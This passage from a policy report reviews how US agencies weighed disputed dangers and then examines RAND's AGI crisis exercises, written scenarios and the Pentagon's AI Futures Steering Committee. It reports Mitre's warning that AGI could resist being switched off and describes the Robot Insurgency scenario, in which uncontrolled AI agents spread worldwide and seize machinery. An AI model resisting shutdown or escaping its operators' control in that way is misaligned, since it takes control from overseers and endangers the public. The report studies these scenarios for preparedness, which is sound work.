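The agencies were less likely to adopt a mistaken theory when they drew on a whole field. In 1974 the CIA relied heavily on one school of thought and was wrong about how the climate would change. The intelligence analysts of 2008 used the IPCC's work and were right about the main direction of change. The open competition for new codes exposed a weak candidate before anyone had to depend on it.

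The National Defense University's climate survey of the late 1970s is a warning about how to do this. It has a good reputation because it asked people with differing views and leaned towards slight warming. But Stewart and Glantz, in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*, a critique published in 1985, found serious faults in the method. The university sent questionnaires to 28 people, most of whom had not trained in climatology, and 19 answered the main question, about temperature in the year 2000. Its researchers sorted them into five groups:

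| Expected change from the late 1960s | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Large cooling (0.3 to 1.2°C) | 1 |
| Moderate cooling (0.05 to 0.3°C) | 3 |
| Little change | 10 |
| Moderate warming (0.25 to 0.6°C) | 4 |
| Large warming (0.6 to 1.8°C) | 1 |

They then averaged the answers into a single forecast, which hid that the coldest and warmest forecasts did not overlap. The questionnaire may also have narrowed the range of answers. Members had to draw their forecasts on a printed graph whose scale covered only 1°C, starting from the last measured temperature, and they received no training in expressing their doubts as probabilities. The university never published the individual answers, and one organiser later said that the raw data had been destroyed.

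Stewart and Glantz tried giving the five members who expected warming four times as much weight as everyone else, but the average rose only from 0.11 to 0.29°C. The Northern Hemisphere warmed by roughly half a degree, which is within the range that four of the 19 had expected. A planner who saw only the average would have thought this much warming unlikely, even though the views of all five groups showed it was a serious possibility.

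Experts read one another's work and may share the same mistake, so their answers to a survey are not independent evidence, even if the questionnaire is well designed. Planners need to know experts' reasons as well as how many hold each view, because a well-argued minority view may deserve a place in the plan.

### Reviews, cheap steps and stopping rules

Outside review has a mixed record. Research on remote viewing had at least three outside reviews. Snyder and Snyder (1979), in *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*, examined all the American research they could find, published and unpublished, and suggested a better experimental method. In 1988 the National Research Council reached a largely negative verdict. Researchers then carried out perhaps 50 to 100 more studies before Mumford, Rose and Goslin's review, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (1995), ended the programme.

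The last review was no more independent than the one before, since David Goslin, who coordinated it, had also directed the 1988 review. But this time the CIA was waiting for the findings to decide whether to take over the programme, and it had asked Mumford and colleagues to judge scientific validity and practical usefulness separately. The auditors who examined nuclear winter in 1986 were not informing any such decision, and the Pentagon carried on much as before.

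Cheap, reversible first steps limited the damage when agencies were wrong. The CIA's cooling papers cost little and committed the government to nothing, so their main error did no great harm. But low cost can also prolong a bad programme. The remote viewing programme was so small that most officials didn't bother to close it. Replacing the government's codes costs billions and is hard to reverse, yet it is the best-founded plan in the table. Low cost is a good reason to begin something doubtful, but once the trial has had time to work, agencies need a better reason to continue.

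A stopping rule would deal with that problem. Suppose officials in 1972 had reckoned that, if remote viewing were real and useful, one attempt in ten would produce something an intelligence officer could act on. The chance of 30 failures in a row would then be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. The agencies could have agreed in advance to stop after 30 failures and settled the matter within a year or two. Supporters might have argued that one success in 100 was worth having, in which case the trial would have needed about 300 attempts to be equally convincing. Either rule would have forced them to say what they were claiming.

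The cases provide little direct evidence that stopping rules work, because no agency set one for a whole programme. The nearest example is the competition for new codes, where everyone understood that a candidate would be eliminated if somebody broke it. When two researchers broke SIKE, its supporters had no grounds for keeping it in the competition. The other cases show only what happened without such a rule. Remote viewing continued for years after a damaging review, and politicians twice ended MEDEA, the programme that gave environmental scientists access to secret data, without any finding that it had failed.

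### What the cases cannot show

Two of the six cases in the table ended in refutation and one in confirmation. These proportions do not show how likely each outcome is, because the cases were chosen to include false alarms, ignored warnings and open questions. Nobody has a full list of the disputed dangers that agencies have considered, so a fair sample cannot be drawn.

Many of the missing cases are secret. British government codebreakers invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea. The government kept this secret until 1997, so for more than 20 years any outsider would have said that academics were first. Some warnings about real dangers may still be secret, as may failures that no agency wants to release. Outsiders can judge even the 2008 intelligence assessment of climate change only from what Fingar told Congress.

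Accounts of what scientists once believed can be wrong even when the published papers are available. In 1985 Stewart and Glantz, who worked at one of the main American centres for atmospheric research, wrote that one could argue that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was that a new ice age was coming. The later count of papers by Peterson and colleagues does not support this. If specialists could misremember their own field after little more than ten years, later writers who rely on recollections are likely to make similar mistakes.

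Plans also affect the events later used to judge them. If agencies replace their codes in time, a quantum computer that can break the old ones may do little harm, and anyone who judges the replacement programme only by whether disaster occurred will think it was an overreaction.

### Judging a plan by what its authors knew

A sound bet can lose. Suppose an agency pays for ten programmes at $2 billion each, against ten unrelated dangers that each have a 10% chance of occurring, and each programme would prevent a loss of $50 billion. On average the agency spends $20 billion to save $50 billion. But the chance that none of the ten dangers occurs is

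0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

About one time in three, an agency that had done everything right would still have ten false alarms and no successes to show a committee. If the committee punished the agency for this record, its successors would learn to prepare only for dangers that were already obvious.

It is therefore fairer to judge the planners by what they knew, what they could easily have found out, and whether their decision followed from it. They do not always do better on this test. The CIA's food paper noted that climatologists could not explain why climate changes or predict how far a change would go. Bryson and Mitchell had also disagreed at a symposium in Dallas in December 1968 about whether dust was causing the cooling. The CIA analysts had good reason in 1974 to doubt that the cooling would continue, and their claim of a growing consensus would have been careless even if it had continued.

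The first small contract for remote viewing was justified by what was known at the time, but the decision to continue after 1988 was not. Weinberger's report on nuclear winter was inadequate because the Pentagon could have compared its own war plans in 1985 and did not. The report is deficient in that respect whatever scientists eventually conclude about smoke. The switch to quantum-resistant encryption will have been a good decision even if nobody ever builds a quantum computer that can break the older codes.

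The National Defense University's survey used a poor method but reached a conclusion that proved broadly right: climate change was very unlikely to have a significant effect on the world's food situation before 2000. A government that copied the method for another danger because it had worked once would be relying on luck.

Agencies can abuse this standard, since almost any failure looks reasonable if the people responsible can wait until afterwards to describe what they knew. The standard works only if agencies record their evidence, their probabilities and any colleagues' dissent at the time. The CIA's food paper recorded one dissent, which is partly why outsiders can now judge the paper.

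Outcomes are still useful for judging forecasts when there are enough of them. Stewart and Glantz point out that when weather forecasters predict a 20% chance of rain, it rains on about a fifth of those days, and that forecasters learned to do this from years of quick feedback. Planners who deal with rare dangers get almost no such feedback, but they can get some by also forecasting smaller questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a rival laboratory will repeat a result.

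## Scenarios and crisis exercises about advanced AI

Planners have no past AGI crises to check their forecasts against, so they have relied on written scenarios and tabletop exercises. RAND has run many of these exercises, and its researchers started from a list of five problems that AGI could create for national security.

### Five problems and the danger of solving only one

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published the list in February 2025. Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks and used to work at the Pentagon, presented it to senators the following month.

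The first problem is a wonder weapon, meaning a sudden and decisive military advantage. In his written testimony, Mitre asked what would happen if a country could gain a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers at the touch of a button. That could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. AGI could also shift power between countries more broadly, for example if one economy or army adopted it much faster than its rivals. It could help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might also act on their own. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre's warning that AGI could behave in ways its designers did not intend, and reports his view that in an extreme case it could resist being turned off. Finally, countries racing to build AGI might become less stable and misjudge one another.

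Mitre and Predd did not estimate whether or when AGI would arrive, but argued that its consequences would be so large that the government should prepare anyway. They also argued that a strategy should not concentrate on a single problem. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with Mitre, gives two examples of why. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is to keep the American lead, but it might push China into a race. A moratorium until developers can control AGI would deal with a rogue system, but another country could use the pause to get ahead. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of one of Mitre's talks, also warns that progress on one problem could make another worse.

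This is the same reasoning as in robust decision making, where a plan that is best in one future may fail badly in others. It justifies rejecting a plan that considers only one of the five problems, but helps less in choosing among plans that consider all five, because the list has no probabilities or weights. The list also leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive and governments waste money and attention on it, which is the main worry of people who see AI as a mirage.

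Mitre's advice to the senators shows how hard the trade-offs are to avoid. According to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he said the government should experiment with national security uses of AI and prepare for contingencies such as loss of control. Contingency plans cost little and would be useful in many futures. But his proposed experiments included a search for possible routes to a wonder weapon. If China learned of it, China would have a reason to speed up its own search.

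### How RAND's exercises work

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises adapt the format RAND developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the exercises. They think AGI's effects are so uncertain that the government will probably make policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance, so it should rehearse those crises.

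Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises an American president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each participant represents the interests of a post, such as secretary of state, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

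In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis and answers questions. The group then discusses its aims and options and recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group has to respond again and reconsider its earlier advice. Notetakers record the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities people wished they had and the plans they wished had already been written. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

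The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, which makes it easy to repeat with busy people. RAND's Rich Girven wrote that the team ran 52 exercises using nine scenarios in about a year, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run "hundreds" of exercises.

The scenarios cover all five problems on Mitre and Predd's list, although the match is rough.

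| Problem | Exercise | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Cyber Surprise | China's new AI system closes off American access to its networks |
| Shifts in power | Economic Crisis | AI disrupts the economy and replaces workers |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Viral Uplift | A virus created with AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
| AI systems acting for themselves | Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack computer-controlled machinery around the world |
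| Instability | Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months |

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The participant table adds up to 50 people: seven current or former principals, ten other current or former officials, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies.

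The four groups had very different members. All 11 people in the fourth group were current or former officials. The third had 12 people, nine of them junior analysts, and no principals, although the report's text describes every group as including some. The exercises therefore show how people who work on AI and security policy think about such a crisis, but only the fourth group closely resembled the committee it was imitating.

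The exercise began with a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. An invented intelligence assessment reported similar attacks in other countries, but nobody knew who was responsible. The group had to decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks.

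In the second turn, a week later, the group learned that autonomous AI agents that no one controlled had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate or reveal their goals.

The groups' choices in the first turn depended mainly on whom they blamed. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition, ideally including China. Against a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

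The groups therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested three "no-regret" responses: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The first and third fit that description well. Isolating data centres is more doubtful, because hospitals and banks may depend on them, so a mistaken shutdown could do serious harm.

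Everyone wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but the groups did not know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including companies abroad. Some participants proposed physical shutdown switches, since software controls might be compromised as well. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Those concerns are reasonable, because a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would also be an attractive target for an attacker.

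In the second turn, participants disagreed most sharply over what to ask of the public. Some wanted citizens to help, possibly by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it, but both agreed the government would need a message ready.

All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, but nobody knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted several things that a government could arrange before a crisis:

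- a team able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, either inside government or through an agreement with AI companies, where most of the experts work
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI
- rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. This view reflects the script more than it reflects AI, because the designers chose how far the agents had spread by the second turn. They write that they deliberately emphasised loss of control because of its potential size, while acknowledging that nobody knows what form it would take. The useful result is the list of what officials would want to have beforehand, most of which would also help against an ordinary cyberattack.

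### How certain officials would have to be

Participants concluded that the government should invest in identifying attackers quickly. How much this would help depends on the cost of waiting to identify them. The table gives invented losses for three responses, in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets. It leaves out terrorists for simplicity.

| Response | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
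|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 40 (0) | 100 (70) |
| Cooperate with China | 80 (40) | 30 (0) |
| Defend networks and wait | 50 (10) | 45 (15) |

Defending and waiting has the smallest worst-case regret, at 15. It also has the lowest average loss when the probability that China was responsible is between about 33% and 85%. On the American intelligence scale, "likely" means 55–80%, so analysts who told the president that China was "likely" to be responsible would have given no reason to confront it yet.

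Suppose instead that a rogue AI spreads so fast that waiting costs 90 rather than 45. Waiting is then never the cheapest response, and the president has to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. Confronting China is cheaper on average when

40*p* + 100(1 − *p*) < 80*p* + 30(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 7/11, or about 64%.

This threshold falls inside the range that analysts call "likely", so a president given that estimate could not tell which option to choose. He or she would quickly need a more precise estimate. Identifying attackers faster would help. Networks that resist the spread of an attack would also help, because they make waiting less damaging, and they would be useful whoever the attacker was.

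### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran Cyber Surprise six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the results.

The players, again acting as the Principals Committee, learn that China has built an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. American spies have long had access to Chinese networks through flaws in the code, but they are losing it because China is fixing the flaws at unprecedented speed.

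Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Other attacks cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens the island's chip factories. The evidence suggests China is responsible but doesn't prove it. An AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to act aggressively. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the system. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared that China would gain a lasting advantage, which they thought might justify risking retaliation.

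This reaction illustrates how the problems Mitre and Predd describe can conflict. The players first learned that China was repairing its own software, a defensive act that still alarmed them because it ended an American advantage. Sabotage might delay a wonder weapon, but China would probably treat it as an attack, and if the later cyberattacks came from an AI outside anyone's control, the two governments would need each other's help.

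Players lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American systems had progressed. The government could find out about the American systems in advance by testing them or asking their developers. Players also wanted plans for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and working with allies.

Both RAND exercises involved cyberattacks that might have come from China, a rogue AI or someone else. In Robot Insurgency, players made cooperation with China a priority once they knew that AI agents were responsible. In Cyber Surprise, which began with a Chinese breakthrough, many players favoured action against China. The exercises had different players, so their opening scenarios may not fully explain the different responses. But it would be unwise to cite either exercise alone as evidence of what American officials would do.

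### Exercises on the other problems

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players hear about a Chinese programme, then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and has asked for government support. The players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought it would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

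A better test of AI systems would help with part of this disagreement, because officials could check whether the company's system did what the company claimed. They would still have to decide how much of a lead over China to give up for safety, which is a judgement about values and how China would behave.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a crisis exercise with 119 participants. The scenario starts with the accidental release of a virus generated with AI, after which governments and other groups compete to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better monitoring for outbreaks, which is close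 to a no-regrets measure because it would also give earlier warning of a natural epidemic.

RAND has also run games about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could handle. They also noted that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They found no good answer to the competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home, while adopting it slowly could make the country lose its position.

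In seven other games, China exploited Americans' worries about AI through a propaganda campaign that led to physical attacks on AI facilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The report calls public trust in AI a national security priority and recommends that AI companies make credible safety commitments. This recommendation matters because people may have good reasons to distrust AI, and a government that treats their doubts as foreign influence is likely to make them more suspicious.

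European governments have also tried the format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly supported and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

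The ministers had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting their own mistake. The Pentagon was in a similar position on nuclear winter, when it had to judge the dangers of its own weapons. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company could no longer solve the problem.

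The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree on a threshold beforehand. It could be as simple as a certain number of hospitals losing their computer systems on the same day, and it would work whether or not investigators had established that AI was involved.

### Written scenarios

An exercise follows one story for two hours, while written scenarios can compare several futures. How useful that comparison is depends on which variables the writers choose.

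Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey produced an early set of scenarios for the intelligence world in 2022. They were connected with the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. They asked experts in government and industry to rate the likelihood and impact of different features of future AI, such as whether a single powerful system would dominate or many systems would interact. The experts were more confident about a world of many systems than about a single powerful agent. They also worried that systems might pursue the wrong goals or seek influence. The researchers published these results shortly before ChatGPT was released, so the ratings are now mainly of historical interest. Planners could still use the method, because it collects separate judgements about each part of a scenario before anyone combines them into a story.

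The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 to prepare for the 2023 international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, powerful and unpredictable systems spread quickly. In another, narrower systems put many people out of work. In the most unusual, "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors lose interest. Britain has since added crisis exercises, including those with FlowGPT, but a disappointing future is harder to turn into an exercise because there may be no emergency for ministers to deal with.

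RAND has also published eight written scenarios about how AGI could affect world politics. They vary mainly in how concentrated AGI development is and which countries benefit. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves everyone else behind. In "Cold War 2", development is spread among many organisations and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. These two variables suit a study of the balance of power. However, all eight assume that AGI is possible, so none can replace "AI Disappoints".

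The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop whose report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures. These include the development within five years of AGI or of artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts consider AGI unlikely within that time, but that alone does not justify ignoring the possibility. The workshop's conclusion is less useful for setting budgets, because no government can prepare equally well for every future.

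The 2022 survey separates likelihood from impact, the British set includes a future in which AI falls short of expectations, RAND's set focuses on who gains power, and the Canadian workshop extends to superintelligence. The sets complement one another, so a government could test a proposed policy against all of them. For instance, buying large numbers of AI chips for the armed forces might look sensible in "Cold War 2" and wasteful in "AI Disappoints", while training officials to assess AI companies' claims would be useful in both.

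The exercises are weaker on futures in which AI disappoints. None of the second turns described above has the players discover that they overestimated AI. The CIA made that kind of error about cooling in 1974, and an exercise could easily include it. For example, after the government in Two Moonshots has promised the company money and provoked China, the players could learn that the company had exaggerated.

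### What the exercises can show

Exercises are good at showing where authority or information is missing. If a group asks for a list of vulnerable infrastructure and nobody can produce one, officials can check afterwards whether such a list exists. This is useful even if the group is not typical.

Repeating an exercise makes it more likely that someone will notice a gap. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups raised the problem that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone planned to use against it. If each group has a one-in-four chance of spotting such a problem, four runs will find it with probability

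1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68,

or 68%. Ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, would raise that to 94%.

The same number of runs is much weaker evidence of what most officials would choose. If RAND had picked its four groups at random, all four would recommend a given response about one time in 20 even if only 47% of such groups favoured it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). But RAND instead looked for agencies involved in AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom others had recommended. Someone who thinks AI is overrated is less likely to receive such an invitation, or to accept it.

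The exercises don't estimate how likely a crisis is. Girven describes their goal as preparedness, not prediction. But people who remember that officials spent months rehearsing an attack by rogue AI may still conclude that officials expect one, just as many readers took the Pentagon's climate scenario for a forecast.

These exercises also cannot identify the best response, because the designers write the second turn in advance. A group that gave excellent advice in Robot Insurgency would still have learned a week later that the agents had spread around the world. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a more responsive format in July 2026, when members of the House of Representatives played against an AI agent acting as China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the agent first disrupted the contractors who supply the American military, then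 attacked undefended logistics software. Players in such a game can see the consequences of their decisions, but how realistic those consequences are depends on how well the agent imitates China. Each game may also go differently, which makes the results harder to compare.

Lists of missing capabilities need similar caution. Players ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just played, so they request disease monitoring after a biological crisis and cyber defence after a cyber crisis. They do not have to pay for these capabilities or give up anything else to get them. A request that recurs in different crises is better evidence. Players in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Two Moonshots, the economic games and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to judge AI systems for themselves.

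Even this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. RAND helped design all of them, and most of the scenarios are designed to leave players unsure what an AI system can do. Some games may also be counted in more than one RAND report. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, some of which used the Business and Civil Society scenario that also appears in the economic report. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios over much of the same period.

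Funding may influence which crises the designers choose. The supporters RAND lists for Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, donors interested in catastrophic risks are more likely to pay for an exercise about them than for one about a government wasting its defence budget on AI that doesn't work.

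Smith and colleagues plan to improve the evidence by changing the exercise. In future runs, players may have a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. If RAND assigned groups at random to play with or without the tool, it could measure whether the tool changed their advice. It could also have the tool give a wrong answer to see how often players notice.

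## What the US defence and intelligence bodies have set up for advanced AI

Players in RAND's games often wished the government had prepared for AGI before the crisis started. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to start preparing by setting up a committee of senior officials to study AI more capable than any in use. In October 2026 President Trump created a separate task force under the director of national intelligence. Meanwhile the Pentagon was adopting existing AI as fast as it could, and the government had closed two offices that looked decades ahead.

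### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries for procurement, research, intelligence and budgets, and the department's chief AI officer.

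The text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and for reducing their risks
- analyse how AI is likely to develop over several time horizons, and which technologies could lead to AGI
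- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own networks would affect doctrine, training, resources and future commanders
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, covering ways for people to override it, the money and staff it needs, and measurable goals
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it

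The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary has to send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish everything in it except a classified annex. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

One strength of the forecasting duty is that it lists several possible routes to AGI, from today's leading models to computer chips modelled on the brain, so the committee cannot meet it by studying only the route that one school of researchers favours.

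But the act does not define AGI. In a Senate bill that seems to be the forerunner of Section 1535, Rounds (2025) had proposed calling the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". When the final text appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. That is a much higher standard than matching people at most intellectual work, and a committee that adopted it would probably forecast a later date for AGI.

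Two of the committee's duties deal only with adversaries. No duty is devoted to an American system that stops obeying its operators, a risk covered only by general references to risk and human override. The committee could still study loss of control, since its first duty is broad enough. Its membership may be a bigger obstacle than the wording of its duties, because everyone the act names works for the Defense Department. The act neither requires nor forbids the committee to consult outside scientists.

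It is unclear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public material up to 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the deadline or that it had met. There appears to be no later public record either. The Pentagon does not have to announce these steps, so the committee may be working without any public record of it.

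The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, is by law a member of the committee. Six weeks after the deadline, his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described the department's AI work to a House subcommittee without mentioning the committee or AGI. The omission only weakly suggests that his office was busy with other work, because he was there to discuss current programmes.

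Even a committee that started on time would have few resources. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act gives it no staff or budget of its own, and that its members already have demanding jobs. They may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the difficult disagreements. A committee that first met in April and then every three months would have met only four times by the end of January. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, and a congressional deadline can help officials compete for their superiors' attention.

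The end date is harder to defend. Demis Hassabis, whose forecast is earlier than most, expects AGI in late 2028 or 2029, after the committee closes. The committee can write a first plan, but somebody else will have to watch the indicators. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act also does not require the committee to produce anything more in the 11 months after its report. They want Congress to use letters and hearings to make sure the committee spends that time putting its findings into practice.

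### Senator Banks's questions

On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, suggesting six areas for the committee to study. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" at the time. In the letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks argues that nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow and that the department should prepare for a variety of possibilities.

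Banks first wanted an assessment of China's progress. He asked which companies, scientists and suppliers of computing power matter most, how well the Pentagon can predict what a Chinese system will do before its release, and how precisely it can measure the gap between Chinese and American AI. He had good reason to ask, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025. Analysts could also check their answers by writing down an estimate before each Chinese release and comparing it with test results a few weeks later. People who plan for rare dangers usually lack such quick feedback.

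He also asked whether the United States would notice if China developed or used advanced AI in secret data centres. He suggested watching electricity, cooling, chip shipments and the pattern of buildings, and asked how China might hide these signs. A secret data centre looks much like an ordinary one, so the signs may be weak.

His other questions are harder to answer. Could AI become so good at AI research that one side gained a lasting lead, and how would American officials know that China was close? Who shapes Chinese thinking about AGI, and do they see its opportunities and risks as Americans do? How do Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones? How might China sabotage American AI development, and what defences exist?

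Knowing what Chinese leaders believe about AGI would help the Pentagon predict what they will do. Their beliefs would be weak evidence about whether AGI is near, just as Soviet interest in telepathy did not show that it worked.

Banks asked about American systems that China might sabotage, but not about American systems that escape their developers' control without sabotage. His question about Chinese security practices comes closest to covering such a loss of control, because a careless Chinese laboratory could have an accident that affected other countries.

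The letter asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, by 2 May. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could improve the committee's chances, because many programmes compete for the Pentagon's attention.

### A proposal for permanent staff

In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a much fuller arrangement in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). He sought to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", to be run by the chief AI officer, to the defence act for fiscal year 2027.

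| | Steering committee | Proposed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | Not defined | A general definition, then tiers based on what systems can do |
| Staff | None of its own | At least half the technical staff have graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or similar experience |
| Crisis exercises | Not required | Required, with response plans |
| Reports to Congress | One | The first within 180 days, later ones every year |
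| End date | 31 December 2027 | None |

The exercises and plans are the most useful part, because they would make the Pentagon write down how it would work with AI developers and the owners of large computer clusters in an emergency, and identify any legal powers, people or relationships it lacked. RAND's players kept finding such gaps, but RAND can't make a department fill them. Harrigan also wanted the findings built into military contingency plans within a year.

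A separate group of analysts would follow China's progress and produce a secret assessment at least once a year. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working in AI laboratories and companies. This would keep their knowledge current, but it might make them reluctant to criticise a future employer.

Other parts of the proposal are riskier. One would have the Pentagon assess the value of its own secret project to build AGI, and another would have it consider borrowing rules for nuclear secrets to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. The studies would be cheap, but studying a secret AGI project could alarm China, as could Mitre's proposed search for a wonder weapon. Tight secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes.

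The amendment would also create a conflict of interest by requiring the chief AI officer, whose main task is to spread AI through the armed forces, to warn of its dangers. The Pentagon had a similar conflict over nuclear winter.

A filed amendment has no force unless the House Rules Committee allows a vote on it, the House adopts it, and it survives negotiations with the Senate. Harrigan's text is therefore evidence of what some members of Congress want, and the Pentagon cannot be judged by whether it has followed it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the drafts of the 2027 act circulating by July did cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI.

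### Adopting AI at speed

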